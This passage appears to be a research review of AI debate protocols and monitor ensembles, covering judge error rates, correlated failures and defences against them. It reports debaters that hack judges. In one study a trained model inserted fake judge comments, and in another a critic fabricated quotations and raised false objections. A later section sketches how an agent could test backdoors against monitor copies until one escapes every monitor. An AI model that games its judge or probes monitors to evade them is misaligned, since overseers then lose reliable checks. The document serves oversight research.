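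A better protocol would need to exploit the structure of human judgement, as cryptographers exploit the code of a program. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like code, but some weaker assumption about it may help.

### Beating every opponent or only a known one

In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, the best way to play whatever the other side does, so Bob follows the same instructions against every Alice. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that for every dishonest Alice, some Bob does well against her, and he may do badly against a different Alice. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, every fixed habit has a winning reply, but no single way of playing beats all habits.

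To train debaters under the weaker guarantee, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he is always close to the best reply to her current tactics. But if her behaviour changes after training, perhaps because she meets a new kind of task, Bob may not know the good reply that the theorem guarantees exists, which is a serious weakness in a scheme that relies on one challenger.

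The guarantees also differ in which questions they cover. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is that, with suitable training, Alice will answer all but a small share of questions correctly. If that share is 5 percent, she may be wrong on 50 questions in a thousand, and the theorem allows those to be the 50 that matter most. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question separately, provided someone runs enough debates on it.

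### What the theorems leave open

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and that both conditions may fail. Two debaters that collude would defeat any of these protocols. Li and colleagues' rules ease the worry about ability, because Bob doesn't need to know anything about the subject and only has to work out the weights and draw at random. For a simple majority vote, an ordinary program could do both, so the outcome would not depend on a second AI.

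Chen and colleagues remove the second debater. Cryptographic proofs of computation also need only one prover, but they require an exact description of the computation, and nobody can describe human judgement exactly. Chen and colleagues show that one prover is still enough if errors in a small share of the human answers would not change the final answer. When that share is 1 percent, their most efficient version needs on the order of 100 spot checks.

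One proposed way to make a task more robust is to ask several people each question and take the majority answer. An earlier impossibility proof shows that if the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. One practical drawback is that the whole procedure for reaching the answer must be fixed beforehand, whereas debaters can break a question down as they go.

Even a perfect debate protocol would cover only part of what a developer has to show. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl 2025) sets out the conditions for arguing that an AI research agent will not sabotage its own company's work. The agent must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must make it mostly honest. It must also stay honest in use, and its work must be able to tolerate some errors. Theorems about debate rules bear mainly on the link between winning and honesty.

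Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can also influence what else the judge takes away from the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater may have several winning arguments and can choose among them based on what else they reveal or suggest.

The proofs depend above all on a reliable judge. Li and colleagues treat the human answer at the end of each debate as correct by definition. If the judge instead wrongly ruled against Alice in 1 percent of debates, an honest Alice would lose about 30 of the 3,000 debates in the example. A dishonest Alice whom Bob catches at the minimum rate would lose about 33, and the difference is too small to tell them apart.

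## Checking that the judge sides with the honest debater

A judge can fail by dismissing a true objection, which lets a fault through, or by upholding a false one and so rejecting correct work. Upholding enough false objections makes the scheme worthless, though it may look like caution.

Suppose developers train Alice by giving her a point whenever the judge accepts her answer, and Bob objects to everything. If the judge dismisses 20 percent of true objections, a wrong answer earns Alice 0.2 points on average. If it upholds 10 percent of false objections, a right answer earns 0.9 points, which is 0.7 more than a wrong one. Now suppose Bob becomes so persuasive that the judge upholds 80 percent of his false objections. A right answer then earns 0.2 points, so Alice gains nothing by being right, even though the judge still upholds 80 percent of true objections. In general, the extra reward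 for being right is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

False objections do similar damage when the system is in use. If 10 of 1,000 results are faulty and the judge has the original error rates, it rejects 8 faulty results and 99 correct ones. More than nine in ten of the objections it upholds are false, so the people who receive its rulings will soon stop taking them seriously.

### Training debaters against a weaker judge

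In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured how a judge's rulings change as debaters learn to win. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

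Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The same model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge never saw the true answers and did not change during training. It gave eight verdicts on each debate, and Alice's reward was the share in her favour, while Bob's was the rest. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the test problems by itself. Alice's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

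When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. She began inserting comments into her solutions that posed as the judge's or Bob's words. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

When Bob took part, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob. Training directly on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap.

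A gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that it lasted. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training. But the debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning alone could delay reward hacking, so the delay may not be entirely due to Bob.

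Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under fifty words. Alice then learned to fool it faster. Letting her reply to Bob's critique brought her accuracy almost back to the level she reached with the normal judge. The extra turn made no difference with the normal judge.

### Critics that win with false objections

These results depend on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Alice's accuracy collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary post of the same title. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues still think a critic trained this way will hack the judge unless something restrains it.

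Even with the limit, Bob wrote in bold capitals and insisted that Alice's solutions contained catastrophic flaws. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on Alice losing. Late in training, he rarely conceded. He made up quotations from her solutions when arguing before the weakened judge.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest Bob during training because developers keep only Alice's first answer afterwards. They compare him to a lawyer who must argue the case whatever the facts. That reasoning doesn't apply to a scheme that still relies on Bob's objections after training. If he objects to everything, the judge can't tell from an objection alone whether there is a flaw, and must decide from his arguments. The word limit may also keep him from explaining a subtle flaw.

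In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on school competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. After about 50 training steps, the judge's rulings became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the version with two critic turns, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, the decline in accuracy was slower.

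The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, presumably because a correct solution remained somewhat more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one. These results come from one random seed per protocol, and nobody knows how long the improvement would have lasted. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would work or just lead to subtler tricks.

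A critic may also know the truth but fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues based Bob's rewards on the true answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on the judge reaching the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too erratic to learn from or too hard to sway.

### Does the critic need training?

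Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, tested debate rules without training anything. They had a model write 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every pair. Picking the solution the judge scored highest out of ten imitates some of the pressure of training. On programming problems, picking more selectively made the chosen solutions less accurate without a critic but more accurate with one.

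When Gould and colleagues also picked the most damaging critiques, it made no measurable difference, which suggests that an untrained critic is enough. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Both results may hold, because choosing the best of ten puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run. Gould and colleagues also used only 28 questions in their main experiments, and their method can't detect a trick that a model learns on one question and reuses on others.

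The cleverer protocols may be harder to train. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used questions about long texts to test prover-estimator debate, where Bob gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what debaters can learn in training. But both debaters had only 1 billion parameters and may have been too weak for texts several thousand words long.

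### When the critic knows more than the judge

Many early experiments gave the judge an artificial handicap. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debates over questions about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not read. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training debaters on such questions made the judge more accurate. But a judge who hasn't read the text mainly needs evidence, whereas an overseer of advanced AI may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

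In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let the judge see everything. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic, using the same model, said whether it agreed. They compared this with consultancy, where one model argues for its own answer without a critic.

The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of one score for how well it identifies right answers and another for how well it identifies wrong ones. A critic helped in three of the five pairings in the table. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem on its own when it reached a correct verdict.

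| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

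The last two gains could be due to chance, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to tell which of these two problems mattered more.

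Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6 percent of verdicts in the successful pairings. For a scheme that needs only a verdict, one answer and one independent critique take much less work than a full debate.

Elasky and colleagues added mathematics in a later report, *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?* (2026). On those problems, whether debate appeared to help depended on the comparison. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.682 after consultancy, and 0.746 after a debate. The critic undid the harm of consultancy's one-sided argument but brought no gain over showing the judge only the answer.

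The later report also suggests that judges often follow the critic blindly. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap arises because the questions critics get wrong tend to be harder. Still, the high checking rates in the table cover only correct verdicts, so they can't show whether the judge also checked when the critic misled it.

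Julian Michael, a debate researcher, raised two objections in reply. The first was that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject about equally often. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts answers at random scores 0.50 if it accepts half of them and about 0.40 if it accepts 90 percent. Elasky and colleagues recalculated their results with a measure on which any random judge scores zero, and the successful pairings still improved. Michael's second objection was that a critic free to agree is closer to an assistant grader than to an opponent. The results are therefore weak evidence about a critic that is rewarded for objecting, like the ones in the training experiments.

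### Checks that mislead

Letting the judge check a few facts can make it side with the dishonest debater more often. *Limited Verification Can Hurt Debate Oversight* (2026) describes debates about invented countries whose descriptions only the debaters could read. The judge could ask another model whether the description supported a statement. A 70-billion-parameter judge sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9 percent of debates when it could ask no questions, 9.4 percent when it could ask two, and 5.3 percent when it could ask five. With twenty questions it made no mistakes, but this was over only 39 debates. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the rate rose from 18.6 percent with no questions to 26.1 percent with two.

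The smaller judge usually went wrong by confirming a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and then trusting the rest of that debater's case. The larger judge more often received a wrong answer from the model it asked to check claims against the text. In one debate, it asked whether the text said that a state had paid a penalty without dispute. The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the checking model answered "no", which damaged the honest debater's case. Better fact-checking would fix that error, but people are also misled by true but irrelevant facts.

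### Human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected judgments from 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about their topic. In the main experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In another group, a single AI argued for one statement, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

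The gain from debate is encouraging, but more than half of it only brought people up to the 50 percent they would have scored by tossing a coin. After the debate they still chose the false statement 42 percent of the time, so an honest debater would win only about 15 percentage points more often than a dishonest one.

Carro and colleagues found two easy ways to get more accurate results from human judges. Combining several people's votes, weighted by each person's confidence, gave 65.3 percent accuracy. Keeping only very confident judgments gave 75 percent, but discarded almost three quarters of the judgments. Group discussion after the debate did not help.

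AI judges gave mixed results on the same material. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which may be chance. Many of these models had probably learned the facts in training, so a debate added little information and could still confuse them. Panels of AI judges were no more accurate with seven members than with three. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent, because judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer even when their own was right.

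Rhetorical tricks can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to confirm any of them separately.

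Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge and had pushed no judge the other way. This selection makes the effect larger than it would be in a random sample of such tricks, but training also selects whatever sways the judge, and does so far more thoroughly. The two studies used different tasks, so any comparison is rough. Still, a shift of 8.6 points against the honest side would take Carro and colleagues' judges from 57.6 percent back to about 49 percent.

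### Testing a judge before relying on it

A designer can test for most of these problems in advance. The test needs several hundred cases with known answers, similar to those the scheme will handle and including many with faulty work.

1. Have the judge assess every case alone, then have the critic assess the same cases. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, the critic is unlikely to help. The judge's own score is also the right baseline, since a comparison with one-sided advocacy can make debate look better than it is.

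2. Give the judge false objections to correct work and false assurances about faulty work. Read its verdicts to see whether it worked through the problem or repeated what the critic wrote. Compare its accuracy when the critic is right with its accuracy when the critic is wrong.

3. Record separately how often the judge dismisses true objections and how often it upholds false ones. A single accuracy figure can hide a judge that rejects nearly everything. Small samples prove little here. To be 95 percent confident that the judge upholds fewer than 5 percent of false objections, a tester needs 59 correct rulings in a row, and for 1 percent the number is 299.

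4. Repeat these measurements under pressure. Picking the best of many answers and critiques is a cheap way to start, at about $500 per question in Gould and colleagues' largest set-up. Then train the debaters and measure both error rates at regular intervals, on cases that the training does not use. If a debater's reward rises while the judge's errors increase, the debater is learning to exploit the judge.

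5. After any repair, such as a word limit or a change in who speaks last, run the whole test again. Include subtle faults that take a long explanation, because a rule that silences spurious objections may silence those too.

The fourth step matters most, because a judge that does well before training can fail soon after training begins. A few cases where the judge is easy to fool may also teach a model a trick that works in others too. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did.

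### Questions without checkable answers

Most of the evidence on training comes from mathematics and code, where answers are objectively right or wrong and a critic can often point to the faulty line. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from flattery or mere plausibility when answers can't be checked this way. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis that the results will carry over to research plans or experimental design.

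Mathematics may also be harder to judge than other subjects. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a faulty step can still end with the right number. Finding a flaw therefore did not prove the answer wrong, and the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. When the judge only has to decide whether an argument holds up, one serious flaw may be enough to reject it.

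Questions that are hard for experts give some idea of how well weak judges choose between answers when they lack the knowledge to follow the argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues studied cases where one of two AI advisers had the right answer. Judges chose correctly 49.2 percent of the time after a standard debate, which is no better than chance. The figure rose to 62.1 percent when the advisers could change their minds and had to look for the exact point where they disagreed. This method assumes that both advisers are trying to find the truth. If a dishonest adviser persuades an honest one to change its answer, the two will agree and the judge will have no objection to examine.

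On matters of opinion, a debater may tell the judge what it wants to hear. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues described a judge to models, then let them choose which side of a subjective question to defend. One judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge over the one they had favoured beforehand. A challenger that behaves this way will not raise an objection that the judge would dislike, so designers should at least keep the judge's views from the debaters.

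Nobody can measure a judge's error rates directly on such questions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a weak judge and using a stronger one, which the debaters never face, as a stand-in for the truth. This would expose tricks that fool only the weak judge. But if both judges fall for the same argument, the error will look like a correct verdict.

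## Estimating how often every checker misses the same fault

Two judges that fall for the same argument have correlated errors, meaning they go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. This is a particular danger for a monitor ensemble, where one flag is enough to stop a faulty action and a fault gets through only if every monitor misses it. The all-miss rate is how often that happens, and it is hard to infer from the monitors' individual scores. Suppose three monitors examine 1,000 faulty code changes and each misses 100. If they all miss the same 100, the all-miss rate is 10%, the same as for one monitor alone. If at least one monitor catches each change, the rate is zero.

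### The formula for two monitors

For two monitors, the all-miss rate depends on how often each one errs and how strongly their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all faults, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both monitors miss exactly the same faults.

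Suppose each monitor misses 10 percent of faults and ρ is 0.3. The first term is 1 percent and the second is 0.3 × 0.09, or 2.7 percent, so 3.7 percent of faults get past both monitors. If their errors were independent, only 1 percent would. The second monitor therefore catches 63 percent of what the first one misses, instead of 90 percent.

A designer can lower this figure by finding monitors that are more accurate or less alike. Reducing ρ from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers joint misses to 2.8 percent. Halving each monitor's own miss rate, with ρ still at 0.3, lowers them to 1.7 percent. Replacing one monitor with a less similar but less accurate one can raise joint misses. If the new monitor misses 20 percent of faults and ρ falls to 0.2, they rise to 4.4 percent.

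### Why pairs are not enough

With three or more monitors, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all the monitors miss the same fault. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this with a four-fault example. The table shows which of the monitors A, B and C miss each fault in two panels.

| Fault | Missed in the first panel by | Missed in the second panel by |
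|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both panels, each monitor misses half the faults and each pair jointly misses a quarter. Independent errors would produce the same rates, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Testing the monitors two at a time therefore can't distinguish the panels, even though the first catches every fault and the second misses a quarter of them.

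In practice, the problem is a small set of faults that no monitor can detect. Suppose again that 1 percent of faults are invisible to all monitors, that they miss the other faults independently, and that each misses 10 percent of faults in total. The correlation between any two monitors' misses is then only 0.09, which seems low enough to ignore. Two monitors both miss 1.8 percent of faults, and three all miss just under 1.1 percent. Adding more monitors cannot bring this below 1 percent, whereas nine monitors with fully independent errors would all miss only one fault in a billion.

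### How often whole panels fail together

Chen looked for such blind spots by giving the same problems to many models and counting those that every model got wrong. All 67 models, from 21 developers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.0 to 8.1 percent). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2 percent. Its prediction was accurate for two models but got worse as more were added, as one would expect if there are some problems that every model gets wrong.

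The format of the questions greatly affected how often every model failed. On every one of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the options and put the questions to 18 models, all 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually guess right. A monitor that only answers "fault" or "no fault" can also be right by luck, so anyone who measures an ensemble should count a catch only if the monitor identifies the actual fault.

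Failing to solve a problem is also different from missing a mistake in someone else's solution. If the models all fail but give different answers, comparing the answers would at least show that something is wrong. Chen's figures therefore show that blind spots exist across developers, but give only a rough idea of how often monitors would miss a fault.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct label was the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators. The judges were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000, but they were all wrong on 51.

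The nine judges chose the same wrong label on 29 of those 51 items. They split between the two wrong labels on the other 22, so a system that compared their answers would have detected a disagreement. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

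Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of votes, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel. For k judges with an average pairwise correlation of r, this number is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. Majority voting got 72.0 percent of the items right, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge.

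The effective number of votes is useful for judging a majority vote, but it can mislead the designer of a monitor ensemble. If 2.18 independent judges each erred on 32 percent of items, they would all be wrong on nearly 9 percent. The actual panel was unanimously wrong on 5.1 percent. For another panel the estimate could be too low, because the formula uses only pairwise correlations.

### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

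Some of these shared failures may be mistakes in the answer key. If 1 percent of its answers are wrong, a perfect model's score drops by only one percentage point, but an ensemble of perfect models appears to have an all-miss rate of 1 percent instead of zero.

Errors in benchmark questions and answer keys are common. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a question about why white clouds should not be allowed near schools. The correct answer according to the key was a general statement about school safety, not the option pointing out that the question made no sense, and every ordinary language model tested scored zero. On an ambiguous word problem, 107 of 134 models chose the more natural reading, which was wrong according to the key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in fifteen benchmarks. One problem asks how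 far a frog jumped but gives distances only for a grasshopper.

Chen's mathematics result is the most vulnerable to error because nobody audited the answer key. As a rough guide, *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions in a sample of 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. If Chen's 330 problems were defective at the same 2 percent rate, the defects would account for about 7 of the 17 shared failures and leave a shared-failure rate of around 3 percent. Automatic grading could also have introduced errors, since an earlier version of Chen's grader misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

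In Chen's programming study, all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 problems. Faulty tests are a less likely explanation here, because Chen kept only problems where a known correct solution passed the same tests. But with so few problems, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 3 to 18 percent.

Ambiguity probably explains many of the shared failures in Kohli's data. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items that human annotators disagreed on most. Only 5 were in the third they disagreed on least, or 1.5 percent of the items there. That is still hundreds of times the rate we would expect if nine judges with the same average error rate made their mistakes independently.

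Faulty answer keys mattered less in a study of rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that an audit flagged 5.5 percent of items, and that removing them changed the models' shared error by only 5.3 percent. On three of the four question sets, averaging 14 or 15 models barely reduced their systematic error. If the models had erred independently, averaging would have reduced it almost fourfold.

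After allowing for errors in the answer keys, a reasonable starting guess is that a panel of capable models will all miss the same 1 to 3 percent of honest mistakes. This estimate comes from tests of mathematics and short sentences, so a designer should replace it with measurements from the actual task as soon as possible.

### Faults that are chosen to pass

Nobody chose the mistakes in those tests to fool a panel, but a proposer that wants to hide a fault can look for one that every monitor misses. Suppose 1 percent of the ways to plant a backdoor escape all the monitors. An agent that picks one at random will almost certainly be caught. If it can first test its attempts on copies of the monitors, it will need about 100 tries on average to find one that works, and can then use it repeatedly.

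The closest evidence comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou trained a small Qwen model to produce answers to GSM8K problems that a judge would accept. The judge was the same model and had no answer key. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent.

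Zhou then showed the answers to a panel of three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. As in a monitor ensemble, one objection was enough to reject an answer. In the mildest of three training runs, the panel accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers from before the training and 55 percent of those from after it. Across all three runs, the average after training was 65 percent.

The judges' individual error rates mattered more than the correlation between their errors. After training, the three judges accepted 91, 57 and 92 percent of the wrong answers. The panel accepted 55 percent, and would have accepted 47 percent if the errors had been independent, so correlation added only about 8 points. Defects in the answer key explain little of the 55 percent. If KisMATH's defect rate holds for the 1,319 problems in Zhou's test, about 26 are defective, and removing them would lower the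 panel's rate by a point at most.

The training had also turned obvious errors into convincing ones. After training, the panel newly accepted wrong answers on 255 problems. On 117 of these, no judge had accepted the model's answer before. When Zhou used the panel as the judge during training, the panel eventually accepted 73 percent of wrong answers, and a larger Qwen model that had played no part in the training was also fooled much more often.

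The model in this experiment had no plan to deceive. It was also small and solving school mathematics, so the percentages won't carry over to a capable agent writing code. But the experiment shows that optimising against one judge can produce errors that others miss too. An all-miss rate measured on honest mistakes is therefore best read as a lower limit on the rate a determined proposer could achieve. It also excludes cases where a monitor sees a fault and deliberately doesn't report it.

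### Many checkers running the same program

Software engineers have dealt with correlated errors for decades. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, hoping to make different mistakes. The system runs all the programs and usually takes the majority result. *Specular* (Ye, Misra and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Knight and Leveson, who argued that the benefit was not worth the effort because separately written programs still had correlated bugs.

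Optimistic rollups can have a worse version of this problem. In the 2022 designs of Arbitrum and Optimism, two large rollups, the judge settled disputes by re-running a step of one compiled program. Anyone who wanted to challenge a result had to use that program too. If it had a bug, every honest checker running it would compute the same wrong result, and nobody would object. A checker with a correct program of its own would lose the dispute, because the judge would re-run the faulty one.

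Ye and colleagues built a rollup whose judge applies the published rules of Ethereum's virtual machine. Checkers can then run any software that follows those rules, and only one of the programs has to be right. They call this 1-of-N-version programming. Writing each program from scratch would be expensive, but Ethereum already has several that different teams maintain. Ye and colleagues adapted two of them, changing 99 lines of code in Geth and 148 in Erigon. Two teams can still misread the same rule, and everyone depends on the judge's own program.

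Monitors in an ensemble can also share parts that make them miss the same fault. Nine monitors that read the same incomplete log will all miss whatever it leaves out, even if different companies trained them. An instruction to ignore test files will likewise make every monitor miss faults in those files. If the model that reviews flags shares the blind spot of the monitors that missed a fault, it may overrule the one that caught it. A designer should therefore list everything the monitors have in common before paying for another model.

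### Choosing monitors that fail differently

Using monitors from different developers makes shared misses a little less likely. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On a leaderboard with 71 of them, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models that erred independently would agree more often than random guessers. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

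Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The AI judges in the study gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. A monitor may therefore be too lenient on an agent it resembles, especially if the monitor is a copy of that agent.

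Kohli's panel shows that using judges from different developers can do little to prevent shared errors. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how pairing models from different families affects joint misses. They asked 15 open models from five families whether claims were true, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier called a probe. Pairing across families cut the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

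The two-monitor formula explains the small effect. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint misses, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. Joint miss rates ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, depending on the pair of models and the dataset. Testing candidate pairs on the task at hand is therefore much more informative than checking who made the models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to shortlist models without any labelled cases. They compress two models' answers to the same open-ended prompt, separately and then together. The more structure the answers share, the more space compressing them together saves. They then remove the part of the saving that comes from the answers' length and the characters they use. On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models that differed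 more by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often, though the relationship was modest.

When Tieman and Markou used the measure to choose five models out of 38, majority votes among the five produced about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes among equally capable models. That is a worthwhile gain for a test that takes little effort. But they studied majority votes on questions with fixed answers, so the effect may differ in an ensemble where one flag is enough.

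### Making a monitor answer first

Changing how the judge works brought a larger improvement. Zhou's judges assessed how convincing a finished answer looked. Telling the judge to recompute the answer hardly helped, and the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, false acceptances fell to 1.2 percent, even though the judge could see the proposed answer the whole time.

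That test covered only 128 problems, so 1.2 percent is about one wrong answer. In a stricter version on all 1,319 problems, the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer and accepted that answer only if it matched its own. It accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers and 97 percent of right ones.

The method works because a judge that reaches its answer independently accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake. Its rate of false acceptances therefore can't be higher than its own error rate, which was 7 percent on these problems. But when Zhou tried the method on programming problems, it helped a judge with 8 billion parameters and made one with 1.7 billion worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. A copy of the proposer is also a poor choice of judge, since it may make the same mistake.

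Oversight often involves work that the monitor can't do itself, or that has no single right answer to compare against. Two correct programs may look completely different, for example, so a monitor can't match them as it would two numbers. A designer might instead ask for something smaller in advance, such as a list of the files that the task should change or a set of tests that a correct program must pass. Zhou suggests such tests as a next step but did not try them. Running tests also adds a check that a convincing explanation can't affect.

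### Looking for contradictions

Contradictions can reveal shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error.

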